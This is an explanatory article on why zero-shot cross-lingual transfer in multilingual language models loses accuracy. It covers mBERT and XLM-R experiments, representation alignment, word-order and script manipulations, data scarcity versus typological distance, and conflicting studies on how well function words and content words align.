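# Why zero-shot cross-lingual transfer fails on function words, idioms and culture-bound vocabulary, and the limits of English as a pivot language

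## What is zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, and what does it depend on?

Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer is a way to get a language model to do a task in a language for which nobody has prepared training examples. Developers take a model that has learned from text in many languages, train it on labelled examples in one of them (the source language, usually English), and then use it in another (the target language). "Zero-shot" means that the model is given no labelled examples in the target language.

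Zero-shot transfer is attractive because it reduces the cost of labelling data. Someone has to read each training example and write down the right answer, and no one can do that for every task in every language. The need is greatest for low-resource languages, which have little digital text and hardly any labelled data. Transfer works well enough to be useful, but the model is usually less accurate in the target language than in the source language. People often attribute this gap to grammatical words, idioms, or vocabulary that belongs to one culture.

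### The procedure

Early research used multilingual encoders, networks that turn words and sentences into vectors (long lists of numbers). The best known is multilingual BERT, or mBERT, which Google released in 2018 after pre-training it on unlabeled Wikipedia text in 104 languages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict hidden words from the rest of a passage and to predict whether one sentence follows another. All the languages share the same parameters and a single vocabulary of word pieces, the short strings the model combines into words. The training uses no parallel data (sentences paired with their translations).

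The next step is to fine-tune the model on a task. A standard task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. Cao, Kitaev and Klein (2020), in *Multilingual Alignment of Contextual Word Representations*, put a single-layer classifier on top of mBERT to turn the vector for a sentence pair into three scores. They trained the whole model on human-labelled English pairs, then measured its accuracy on pairs in other languages.

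For that last step they used XNLI, the standard test of this kind. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) built it by collecting 7,500 new English sentence pairs, hiring professional translators to put them into 14 other languages, including Swahili and Urdu, and copying the English labels across. This works only if the relation between the two sentences survives translation, which it mostly does. Bilingual annotators recovered the agreed English label for 85% of a sample of English pairs and 83% of a sample of French ones. In one pair, however, "upright", which follows from "standing", became "sitting upright" in Chinese, turning an implication into a contradiction. A more serious limit is that every sentence was first written in English. Conneau and colleagues acknowledge that a translated test cannot capture cultural differences between languages, so XNLI reveals little about expressions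 that only a Greek or a Swahili speaker would have used.

Cao and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent:

| | English | Spanish | French | German | Bulgarian | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, trained on English labels only | 80.4 | 74.5 | 73.4 | 70.4 | 68.7 | 67.0 |
| mBERT, trained on data in the test language | 81.9 | 77.8 | 76.8 | 75.9 | 73.6 | 71.6 |

The top row shows zero-shot transfer. Its scores are well above the 33% or so expected from guessing, so a great deal carries over, but the score is 5.9 points lower for Spanish than for English, and 13.4 points lower for Greek. This fits the findings of Pires, Schlinger and Garrette in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) that transfer works even between languages in different scripts, and works best between languages of similar structure.

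The bottom row shows that failed transfer accounts for only part of the loss. Its non-English scores come from training mBERT on English data machine-translated into the test language, a method called *translate-train*. For Greek, this means training on English inference pairs translated into Greek, which recovers 4.6 of the 13.4 points lost relative to English. Translation errors and mBERT's weaker modelling of Greek probably each explain some of the remaining gap. A low score in a target language is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that transfer from English failed.

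*Translate-test* instead translates the Greek input into English and passes it to an English classifier. English then serves as a *pivot language*, a language that text or computation passes through between two others. A service that translates Finnish into Korean through English also uses English as a pivot.

Transfer depends heavily on how well the encoder represents the target language. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) introduced XLM-R, a larger encoder trained on 2.5 terabytes of web text in 100 languages, again without parallel data. XLM-R scored 89.1% in English, 82.9% in Greek and 73.9% in Swahili. The Swahili figure for mBERT was 50.4%. Both models were fine-tuned on the same English labels, so the gain came from more text, a bigger model and longer training.

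The same experiments showed a trade-off that the XLM-R team named the curse of multilinguality. In a model of fixed size, adding languages at first helps those with little text, which benefit from data in related languages. After that, the languages compete for the model's limited capacity. Average accuracy on XNLI fell from 71.8% to 67.7% as the number of pre-training languages rose from 7 to 100. A larger model eases this problem but doesn't fix the uneven supply of text. The XLM-R corpus held about 300 gibibytes of English and 0.3 of Hausa, and the team put the usual minimum for training such a model at a few hundred mebibytes.

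### Why it works without translations

Nothing in the pre-training links one language to another, so it is not obvious that transfer should work. An early guess was that strings shared by many languages, such as "DNA", "Paris" and the numerals, might act as anchors for everything else.

Karthikeyan K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, tested the guess with an invented language. They shifted the code of every character in the English Wikipedia by a constant to create "Fake-English", which has the grammar and word statistics of English but shares no characters with any other language. A model pre-trained on Spanish and Fake-English, and fine-tuned on labelled Fake-English, scored 70.9% on the Spanish part of XNLI, compared with 72.3% when they used real English. The difference for Hindi was half a point, so the anchors help very little.

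The model needs structured text. When the same team replaced the Spanish text with random words drawn at their natural frequencies, accuracy dropped to 35.4%, barely above guessing. Scrambling the word order also lowered accuracy, but by less.

In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) trained eight-layer models on pairs of languages, giving each language its own copy of some of the lower layers. Separating the bottom three layers lowered the XNLI score by 3.4 points. When the input vectors and the bottom six layers were separate, Russian and Chinese fell to about the level of guessing, though French still scored 51.6%. Shared parameters are therefore essential. Yet even when the team trained a separate BERT model for each language, the models arranged their vectors so similarly that a simple linear mapping could align them. Wu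 and colleagues suggest that different languages produce similarly shaped spaces, and that a model with limited capacity saves space by representing similar meanings in similar places. The experiments make this plausible but do not directly test whether models save space this way.

This overlap is usually called *representation alignment*. The survey *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser, 2024) defines it by two criteria. One is that words or sentences with similar meanings should have more similar vectors, across languages, than those with different meanings. This criterion has a weaker and a stronger form. Let *u*ᵢ be the vector of an English word, *v*ᵢ the vector of its German translation, and *s* a measure of similarity such as the cosine of the angle between them.

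- Weak alignment: *s*(*u*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ) > *s*(*u*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) for every other German word *j*. Of all the German words, *Katze* lies closest to *cat*.
- Strong alignment: *s*(*u*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ) > *s*(*u*ᵢ, *u*ⱼ) for every other English word *j*. *Katze* lies closer to *cat* than *dog* or any other English word of different meaning does.

The other criterion is that a classifier trained on the source language should be able to find the relevant patterns in the target language's vectors. This is a weaker requirement than strong alignment, because a classifier can give weight to the parts of a vector that matter for the task and ignore the parts that mark the text as Greek. Hämmerl and colleagues argue that this is why transfer succeeds even though the vectors of two languages never coincide. They doubt that strong alignment across many languages is possible without losing useful information.

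(The word "alignment" has other senses nearby. Word alignment means the links between words that translate each other in a pair of parallel sentences, and in work on chatbots "alignment" means training a model to behave as people want.)

### Words without a neat counterpart

*Cat* and *Katze* are easy to pair. Both are *content words*, which are nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with a meaning of their own. *Function words* are the small, fixed set of grammatical words, such as articles, prepositions, pronouns and auxiliaries. Russian has no articles, so it has no word to pair with the English function word *the*.

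An *idiom* is a fixed expression whose meaning cannot be worked out from its words. English *kick the bucket* and German *den Löffel abgeben* ("hand in the spoon") both mean "to die". *Culture-bound vocabulary* consists of words and phrases whose meaning, connotation or force depends on the customs of one community. Japanese colleagues thank each other at the end of the working day by saying *otsukaresama*, which literally means something like "you must be tired". A *lexical gap* occurs when one language has a word for a concept and another does not. German has *übermorgen*, for which current English uses the phrase "the day after tomorrow".

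Words and phrases that are hard to translate do not necessarily make a model less accurate, because a classifier may not need them. It is still reasonable to suspect them, since Hämmerl and colleagues list cultural differences and imperfect translation of concepts among the reasons why the vector spaces of two languages may differ in shape.

### The same setting in generative models

Most people now encounter language models as chatbots and agents, which generate text. Developers pre-train these models to predict the next word, then train them further on instructions paired with good answers and on preferences, which are judgements of which of two answers is better. English dominates this later training too. Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) describe it as still predominantly English-centric in *English is Not All You Need*, and *Pragyaan* (2025), a paper on data for Indian languages,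 describes the available instruction and preference datasets the same way. One large public set of preference votes, from a site where users compare chatbots, covers 126 languages, but according to *mR3* (2025), 52% of it is in English, followed by Polish at 10% and Russian at 7%.

The pre-training text is also skewed toward English. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, note that about 90% of the documents used to train Meta's Llama 2 were in English, compared with about 40% of CommonCrawl, a large public archive of web pages. Few developers publish such figures, so Takase and Honda had open models generate 100,000 passages each from an empty prompt and counted the languages. English made up a far larger share of the output than it does of the web.

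A person who asks a chatbot for advice in Yoruba thus relies largely on behaviour that the model learned from English. This is a looser version of zero-shot transfer, since the training mixture may include some Yoruba. Dhaliwal and colleagues recreated the strict version. They fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and on calls to software tools, and tested them in Telugu, which none of their fine-tuning mixtures contained. Fine-tuning in almost any language improved results in all the languages they tested.

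### The gap in 2026

On exam questions, the best models score almost as well in other languages as in English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports each Claude model's score on Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of a broad multiple-choice exam, as a percentage of the same model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.8% in Spanish, 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba, while the small Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0% in Yoruba. Anthropic calls these scores zero-shot in the term's other common sense, meaning that the prompt contains no worked examples. An earlier version of *Multilingual support* used a different translation of the exam, and no Claude model in it reached more than 80.3% in Yoruba.

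Similar averages can hide differences on individual questions, however. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four leading models of 2025 on 433 engineering questions in both Persian and English. Each model's average accuracy differed by at most 2.5 points between the languages, but each answered between 13.6% and 19.6% of the questions correctly in one language and wrongly in the other. The averages stayed close because the questions missed only in Persian roughly offset those missed only in English. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

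Faulty tests can also make the gap look larger than it is. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found that GPT-5 scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English on a standard set of school mathematics problems. More than half of the difference came from a scoring script that misread French number formats, such as 2.000 for two thousand, and most of the rest came from mistranslated questions. After the script and questions were corrected, the gap was 1.2 points, or three questions out of 250.

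Bad translation cannot fully explain the gaps between languages, because they also appear where people have checked the wording. For *XLGoBench*, Jain, Jyothi and colleagues (2026) generated puzzles from a few templates that native speakers had verified in each language. In one, the model must work out a merchant's final wealth after a jumbled series of transactions. Models solve short puzzles in every language, so an easy test would not reveal the gaps. They fail on very long puzzles in every language. In between, they stay accurate on longer puzzles in English than in the other languages, and the gaps are largest for Tamil and Telugu.

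The difference is larger on longer practical tasks. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) had seven AI agents carry out errands in a simulated phone environment with email, calendar and shopping apps. The agents worked in English and ten other widely spoken languages, including Spanish, Hindi and Japanese. All seven did better in English, by 8.8 to 18.4 points. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82.7% of the tasks in English and an average of 73.6% across the other ten languages. The researchers attributed 55% of that model's gap to errors by the agent, 35% to defects in the machine-translated tasks and the rest to the automatic grader.

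For smaller languages, the evidence is thinner and the gaps are often wider. Models in *Left Behind* (2026) scored 13.8 to 16.7 points lower on prompts in Kazakh or Mongolian than on prompts in English, and one model designed to be multilingual answered in a related but wrong language. There is a similar gap in translation. On the 0-to-1 scale of *M-GATE* (2026), the best recent models reach about 0.74 for low-resource languages, while the average for high-resource languages is 0.85. The earliest models in the comparison averaged 0.33 for low-resource languages.

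## Which differences between languages cost accuracy?

The mismatch between the vectors of a Greek sentence and its English translation is harmless for some tasks but severely reduces accuracy on others.

### When a mismatch does harm

The simplest classifier multiplies each number in a sentence's vector by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. Let *f*(*x*) be the encoder's vector for sentence *x*, *w* the list of weights and *b* the constant:

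score(*x*) = *w*·*f*(*x*) + *b*

A score above zero means "yes". Training on English labels fixes *w* and *b*. Now let *x*′ be the Greek translation of *x*, and let δ be the difference between their vectors, so that *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) + δ. Then:

score(*x*′) = *w*·(*f*(*x*) + δ) + *b* = score(*x*) + *w*·δ

The score changes by *w*·δ, the length of *w* times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. If δ is at right angles to *w*, the score does not change, however long δ is.

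Suppose that *w* = (2, 1) and *b* = −1, and that a favourable film review in English has the vector (1, 1). Its score is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the classifier correctly labels it positive. One translation has the vector (−1, 5). Here δ = (−2, 4), which is about 4.5 units long, but *w*·δ = −4 + 4 = 0, so the score is still 2. Another translation has the vector (0, 0.5). Here δ = (−1, −0.5), which is about 1.1 units long, and *w*·δ = −2.5. The score falls to −0.5 and the label changes to negative, even though this translation is four times closer to the English review than the first one is.

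If δ were the same for every Greek sentence, *w*·δ would be constant and changing *b* would cancel it. When δ varies from sentence to sentence, no single value of *b* can do this. Each task also has its own *w*, so transfer between the same two languages can work well on one task and badly on another.

Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) tested this in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They trained XLM-R to give a sentence and its translation more similar vectors, using four language pairs in turn, then trained it on English labels and tested it in nine languages. With the encoder frozen, so that only the classifier learned from the labels, the alignment step raised accuracy at classifying sentences from 72% to between 82% and 87%. It added only 1 to 4 points to part-of-speech tagging (marking each word as a noun, verb and so on).

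But the formula describes only the last step of the computation. Fine-tuning the whole encoder changes *f*, and therefore δ. When Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned the whole encoder, sentence classification reached 88% without the alignment step, and adding that step changed the result by at most one point. They also found that the parameter changes that improve alignment are often nearly orthogonal to those that improve task performance.

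### Errors that better alignment cannot fix

Even if δ is zero, the classifier can be wrong because the correct label differs between communities. A bare request such as "pass the salt" may be rude in one community and ordinary in another. If the request and its translation have the same vector, a politeness classifier must give them the same label, which will be wrong for one of them.

A model may also have been trained on too little text in the target language. Its vectors for favourable and unfavourable reviews may then overlap so much that no choice of *w* separates them.

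Labelled data in the target language helps tell these causes apart. A classifier trained on Greek labels can learn a *w* that suits both the Greek vectors and Greek judgements. This removes much of the error from mismatched vectors and from labels that apply differently in Greek. Any remaining errors suggest that the model represents Greek poorly or that the task is hard in any language.

### Altering one property at a time

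Real languages differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which differences reduce accuracy. Several teams have therefore compared a language with an altered copy of itself. The copy has the same content, labels and amount of text, so the vectors are the main remaining explanation for any loss of accuracy.

Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021), in *When is BERT Multilingual?*, did this with English, French, Hindi and Arabic. They altered each language's Wikipedia text in four ways and trained a small encoder on each of the 16 pairs of original and copy. To measure zero-shot transfer, they fine-tuned each encoder on labels in the original language and tested it on the copy. The table shows how many points lower this scored than fine-tuning the same encoder on labels in the copy, averaged over the four languages.

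| Change to the copy | Inference (XNLI) | Finding names | Part-of-speech tagging | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New script | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Word order of another language | 0.9 | 14.6 | 4.4 | not tested |
| Random word order | 3.6 | 26.3 | 11.2 | not tested |
| Reversed word order | 10.2 | 49.1 | 30.2 | 32.8 |

Changes in word order reduce accuracy least on inference and most on finding names. A change of script alone reduces accuracy very little, which agrees with the earlier Fake-English experiment.

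Combining changes can lower accuracy by far more than the sum of their separate effects. For English, XNLI accuracy fell 2 points with a new script and 3 with reversed text, but 19 with both. On part-of-speech tagging, reversed text scored 42 points lower in a new script than in the old one. When the word order was realistic instead of reversed, adding a new script lowered scores by only 1 to 6 more points. But that word order was French, which is close to English, so the result may not hold for a language such as Japanese.

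Deshpande and colleagues then asked whether the alignment of word vectors explains these losses. In a copy with a new script, every word piece has exactly one true counterpart, so they measured how often a piece's nearest neighbour in the other language was that counterpart. The rank correlation between this rate and transfer quality was 0.94 on XNLI, 0.93 for finding names and 0.89 for tagging. The correlations are strong but appear to rest on only six variants, all with a new script. They also do not show that raising alignment would raise accuracy, which Veitsman and colleagues tested with mixed results.

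Chai, Liang and Duan (2022), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual Masked Language Models*, tried to separate two aspects of word order. One is the order of phrases, such as whether the verb comes before its object. The other, which they call composition, is the grouping of words into phrases. For example, "two" and "papers" form "two papers", which combines with "read". They trained each encoder on English and one other language, with no shared word pieces, and altered only the English. They then fine-tuned the encoders on altered English and tested them on the unaltered target language.

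| English text | Spanish | Russian | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78.1 | 73.9 | 69.5 |
| Phrases shuffled, grouping kept | 76.4 | 71.3 | 70.2 |
| All words shuffled | 39.8 | 35.1 | 39.2 |

These are XNLI accuracies in per cent, and guessing gives 33. Shuffling the phrases barely changes accuracy, and helps slightly for Hindi. Shuffling all the words destroys transfer. The model still scores about 70% on the shuffled English, because it can judge many pairs by which words occur together. Smaller changes, such as moving English verbs after their objects, shifted the target-language scores by about a point at most.

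Pires and colleagues had found much larger differences in accuracy between languages with similar and dissimilar word order. Chai and colleagues reply that such comparisons use real languages, which also differ in many other ways. Their own result on composition helps to explain why transfer is possible, since all human languages group words into phrases, but not why Greek does worse than Spanish.

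Chai and colleagues also tested sentence retrieval, in which the model finds a sentence's translation by picking the nearest vector. Shuffling the phrases lowered the Russian score from 78.1% to 49.4%, compared with a loss of under 3 points on XNLI. They attribute the larger drop to shorter sentences and the lack of any training for the task. Another possible reason, based on the formula, is that retrieval compares whole vectors, so every part of δ affects the result, while a trained classifier responds only to the part along *w*.

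A model can adapt to some of these changes if it gets labels in the new language. *Oolong* (Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou, 2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, an encoder trained only on English, on altered English, which tests adaptation rather than zero-shot transfer. On English inference, accuracy fell from 88% to 86% with French or Japanese word order, and to 82% with random order. Scrambling or resetting the model's starting vector for each word reduced accuracy to between 34% and 53%. Further training on 15 million tokens of text raised it to only 72% or 73%.

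The results differed on a task that depends on grammar, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English. The score, a correlation that is zero for guessing, fell from 0.58 to 0.16 with French word order and 0.21 with Japanese word order. Further training raised these to 0.45 and 0.47. Differences in word order therefore do little harm on tasks about meaning but serious harm on tasks about form, while losing track of which word is which does serious harm on both.

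### How a model finds out which words correspond

Randomizing word order lowered scores by only 3.6 points in Deshpande and colleagues' experiment but by almost 40 in Chai and colleagues'. A likely reason is that the first team's scrambled copies kept the original words, so the model didn't have to learn which words matched. Without shared words, a model has to infer the matches from how words combine, and scrambling removes that evidence.

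Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, isolated this kind of inference. They trained a tiny generative model on two invented languages that share no symbols but describe the same arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after 112 as hours do on a clock. When the model learned only addition, its vectors for the two languages varied along almost the same directions, but a given number's vector in one language was unrelated to its vector in the other (average cosine 0.015). Addition alone cannot determine which number each symbol stands for, because doubling every number in one language would leave all its sums correct, since 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*).

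Subtraction settles one case, because *a* − *a* is always zero. Taking the larger of two numbers settles all of them, because it reveals their order. Riemenschneider and Frank then trained a classifier in one language to recognise sums equal to 0 or to 1, and tested it in the other, where guessing gives 50%:

| What the model had learned | Recognising 0 | Recognising 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 49% | 49% |
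| Addition and subtraction | 81% | 52% |
| Addition and the larger of two numbers | 78% | 77% |

Transfer worked only for the numbers whose vectors aligned, as the formula implies. Riemenschneider and Frank expect alignment to vary in real languages too, and to be less reliable for rare words and low-resource languages, but they did not test this.

Shared word pieces matter far more in some generative models than in the early encoders. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained 24 small models, each on English and one other language, and varied which word pieces the two languages shared. After fine-tuning on English inference, the English–Spanish model with ordinary sharing scored 74.6% in Spanish, and the one with no shared pieces scored 42.7%. The English score fell only from 78.8% to 76.7%. Without shared pieces, the Arabic score fell from 61.3% to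 32.9%, which is about what guessing would give.

For distant languages, accuracy depends on which pieces they share. Arabic scored 61.1% when it shared only the half of the overlapping pieces whose meanings were most alike in the two languages, and 49.4% when it shared only the other half. For Spanish, the two scores were almost the same.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Chai and colleagues, whose encoders reached 78% in Spanish without any shared pieces. The models differ in training objective, text and length of training, and neither experiment isolates the cause. It would be rash to assume that the reassuring findings about encoders also apply to chatbots.

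Factual knowledge depends on shared words even more than inference does. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, added invented facts, such as the name of a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, to the training text of generative models. In a model trained on English and Arabic, each occurrence of a fact in the other language was worth 0.9% as much as an occurrence in the language of the question.

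They next trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in the numbers assigned to their word pieces. Even at 7 billion parameters, the model still did not transfer facts between the copies. Grammar, culture and quantity of text were identical in both, so they cannot explain the failure. Tying together 20% of each pair of matching word vectors raised the value of a foreign reading to 8.6%, and tying half raised it to 82.7%. When Gaber and colleagues replaced Arabic words with English ones from a dictionary before training, the value rose from 0.9% to as much as 12.6%, which still leaves most of the barrier between real languages in place.

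What people write about in each language also affects transfer. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained small generative models on invented biographies in two artificial languages. All the models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language in which the facts appeared during training, but recall in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. This cross-language recall was worst when the language was easy to recognise and also helped to predict the answer, as when Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do. Balancing the answers across the two languages improved it, even when no fact appeared in both. Deshpande and colleagues found a similar effect in encoders. Transfer in finding names was 17 points better when the original text and its copy in a new script both came from Wikipedia than when one came from Wikipedia and the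 other from the wider web.

Grammar also seems to transfer only weakly between languages. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) found that language models learning a second language make only slight use of evidence about sentence structure from the first.

### Where in the model languages meet

Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *First Align, then Predict*, located the alignment in mBERT by resetting two of its 12 layers to random values, fine-tuning the model on English, and measuring how much accuracy it lost. In parsing (working out the grammatical links between words), resetting layers 1 and 2 lowered accuracy by 1 point in English but by an average of 16 points in other languages. Resetting layers 11 and 12 lowered it by 0.1 points in English and raised it by a point in the other languages.

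The model aligns languages mostly in its lower layers, and its upper layers solve the task in much the same way for all of them. The similarity of English and Russian vectors rose until layer 5 and then declined. To check whether the lower layers simply help with any unfamiliar text, Muller and colleagues repeated the test on other kinds of English, such as literature and web pages. Resetting the lowest layers lowered scores by about 1 to 2 points there, compared with 6 to 8 points in French.

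Generative models differ in their top layers because they have to turn their internal vectors back into words of a particular language. *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025) found that alignment between languages is low in the bottom layers, rises in the middle and falls again near the output. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) also found that alignment was concentrated in the middle layer of one small model, and reported that better-aligned models transfer better between languages.

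The upper layers also matter when the correct answer depends on the place. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) reports the effects of shifting a model's internal vectors while it answered questions. Shifting them toward English helped general knowledge most at layer 20. Shifting them toward the local setting helped with culturally specific questions most at layer 28, and did not reduce general knowledge at that layer. This suggests that a model can share meanings across languages and still give different answers, provided it does these things at different layers.

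### Distant languages or too little text?

Typological distance is the degree to which two languages differ in grammar, vocabulary and sounds. Many languages that are distant from English also have little digital text, so either the distance or the shortage of text could explain a low transfer score, though researchers often blame the distance.

Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, tried to separate the two using older word vectors, which represent each word the same way regardless of context. They trained the vectors for each language separately, then used a small dictionary to find a rotation that aligned the English vectors with those of the other language. Each test word scored 1 divided by the rank of its correct translation among its nearest neighbours, so a translation ranked second scored 0.5, and they averaged these scores over the test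 words.

With the full Wikipedias, Spanish scored 0.572 and Quechua 0.066. When the team cut the Spanish text to the size of the Quechua Wikipedia, Spanish fell to 0.037 and Quechua scored 0.054. With so little text, Spanish was as hard to align with English as Quechua, but both scores are close to zero, so the method had failed for both languages. The comparison shows that a shortage of text is enough to ruin alignment. It doesn't show how Quechua would do with as much text as Spanish.

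Even English is hard to align with itself when one corpus is small. One study matched vectors from a small English corpus to vectors from the full English Wikipedia. It took a million sentences to match every common word to itself, and five million for rarer words. Most low-resource languages have smaller Wikipedias than that.

Basque and Galician are more informative, because their scores are well above zero. The table shows how the gap to Spanish changed as Vulić and colleagues made the texts more alike. Basque has a lot of word endings, and the last step removes many of them by reducing words to their dictionary forms.

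| Texts compared | Spanish | Basque | Gap | Spanish | Galician | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedias | 0.757 | 0.466 | 0.291 | 0.757 | 0.689 | 0.068 |
| Same size | 0.662 | 0.411 | 0.251 | 0.680 | 0.663 | 0.017 |
| Same size and topics | 0.663 | 0.420 | 0.243 | 0.669 | 0.671 | −0.002 |
| Also dictionary forms only | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.129 | 0.619 | 0.596 | 0.023 |

The amount and topics of the text account for the whole gap between Spanish and its close relative Galician, but only about a sixth of the gap between Spanish and Basque. The last step reduced the Basque gap most, but mainly because Spanish got worse, so it is weak evidence that word endings caused the gap. The result was similar for Bengali and Tamil, where the gap shrank only from 0.152 to 0.121. Vulić and colleagues conclude that non-matching vector spaces result largely from poor training conditions, but their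 figures are also consistent with a considerable effect from differences between the languages themselves.

More text also helps multilingual encoders, and it was one reason XLM-R did much better than mBERT in Swahili. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025) tested models on tasks about word meanings and found that accuracy in a target language depended more consistently on the amount of pre-training text than on grammatical similarity. Text amount and grammatical similarity were highly correlated, so part of the apparent effect of grammar may be due to data. Distance between languages may still reduce accuracy indirectly. The survey *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that related languages help each other in a shared model, while distant ones interfere more and break the shared vocabulary into smaller pieces.

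Similar grammar evidently does not make up for a shortage of text. Azerbaijani and Turkmen both have little text and belong to the same branch of the Turkic family, yet *From Neurons to Semantics* reports an alignment score of only 0.39 for them in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, compared with 0.73 for English and German.

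## Are function words harder to match across languages than content words?

Two teams compared function words with content words in BERT models in 2020 and got opposite results. Function words seem an obvious cause of failed transfer because they make up a large share of any text and languages differ greatly in which ones they have. Dictionaries are of limited help with them, because the right translation of *at* or *of* depends on the rest of the sentence.

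### Two opposite results

Cao and colleagues used proceedings of the European Parliament, which pair English sentences with Bulgarian, German, Greek, Spanish and French translations. For each English word, they searched all the foreign sentences for the word with the most similar mBERT vector. They counted a hit only if the search found the right word in the right sentence. They also ran the search in the other direction. To compare word classes, they kept only the first occurrence of each word. The table shows the share of hits.

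| Word class | mBERT | After training on parallel text |
|---|---|---|
| Determiners (such as *the*) | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Prepositions | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Conjunctions | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Pronouns | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Auxiliaries | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| **Function words, average** | **0.70** | **0.88** |
| Nouns | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Adverbs | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Adjectives | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Verbs | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| **Content words, average** | **0.54** | **0.89** |

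Function words were easier to match than content words. Even auxiliaries, the lowest-scoring function words, did as well as nouns, the highest-scoring content words. One sentence in the paper states the overall finding backwards, but the table and abstract both support it as given here.

The right-hand column shows mBERT's scores after further training that pulled the vectors of matching words together. The difference between the two groups has disappeared. However, these scores include word pairs used in that training, so they are weak evidence of how well the model would match new words.

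Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *What makes multilingual BERT multilingual?*, trained their own BERT on a million Wikipedia sentences in each of 15 languages. They took word pairs from bilingual dictionaries and averaged each word's vectors over all its contexts. Each word scored 1 divided by the rank of its correct translation, as in the word-vector experiments of Vulić and colleagues.

| | Spanish | German | French | Turkish | Arabic | Russian | Average |
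|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | 0.558 | 0.392 | 0.600 | 0.491 | 0.310 | 0.403 | 0.459 |
| Content words | 0.577 | 0.419 | 0.647 | 0.542 | 0.387 | 0.493 | 0.511 |
| Difference | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.047 | 0.051 | 0.077 | 0.090 | 0.052 |

Here content words are easier to match than function words in every language. The choice of languages can explain only part of the disagreement, because Spanish, German and French appear in both studies. It may still matter, since the gap between content and function words is smallest in those three. All five languages that Cao and colleagues paired with English have a definite article, as English does, while Russian and Turkish have none.

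The smaller training corpus is an unlikely explanation. Function words are so frequent that even a small corpus contains many examples of them. A shortage of text should therefore harm content words more, but Liu and colleagues found that function words fared worse.

A more likely cause is how each team chose and represented its words. One sentence in the parliamentary proceedings reads "Like other speakers, I would like to support the call". Its German translation has *wie* for the first *like* and *möchte* for the second, so each occurrence has its own correct match in parallel text. Averaging over contexts instead merges the preposition and the verb into one vector, and Liu and colleagues then gave each word its most common part of speech. A sentence pair also shows whether *the* should match *der*, *die*, *das* or *den*, which a dictionary can't do. Averaging, single part-of-speech labels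 and dictionary matching probably blur the results for function words more than for words like *apple*.

Neither team varied these choices one at a time, so this explanation is untested. Their results also differ for adjectives, which were the easiest content words to match for Liu and colleagues but among the hardest for Cao and colleagues. Such rankings evidently depend a lot on how researchers measure them.

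### Do words align because people use them in similar ways?

Cao and colleagues suggest that mBERT aligns two words when they occur in similar contexts. The model learns by predicting hidden words, so a word's vector depends largely on the words around it. In "she sat ___ the chair", only a few prepositions fit the gap, and the same is true of the equivalent German sentence. In "she sat on the ___", hundreds of nouns would fit. Each function word therefore has a distinctive pattern of use, which the model can match in another language, while many nouns have nearly the same pattern. Similarly, in Riemenschneider and Frank's arithmetic experiment, a number aligned across the two invented languages only when the operations gave it a role that no other number had.

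To test the idea, Cao and colleagues ranked the words of each language by frequency and compared each word's rank with that of its translation. The larger the difference in rank, the less often mBERT found the right match. This fits their hypothesis but is weak evidence for it. Two words among the hundred most frequent can't be more than 99 places apart, while two rare words can be thousands of places apart even if people use them about equally often. The result could simply mean that mBERT represents frequent words better.

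Cao and colleagues expect function words to have similar uses only in languages with similar structures. The larger differences that Liu and colleagues found for Arabic and Russian are consistent with this.

### Words without a counterpart

Both studies tested only words that have a match, but many function words have none. The table shows "I ate the apple" in four languages. The German example comes from Cao and colleagues.

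| Language | Sentence | Links to English | Words without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | *Ich habe den Apfel gegessen* | I–*ich*, ate–*gegessen*, the–*den*, apple–*Apfel* | *habe* |
| Russian | *Ya s"yel yabloko* | I–*ya*, ate–*s"yel*, apple–*yabloko* | the |
| Japanese | *Watashi wa ringo o tabeta* | I–*watashi*, ate–*tabeta*, apple–*ringo* | the, *wa*, *o* |
| Turkish | *Elmayı yedim* | ate–*yedim*, apple–*elmayı* | I, the |

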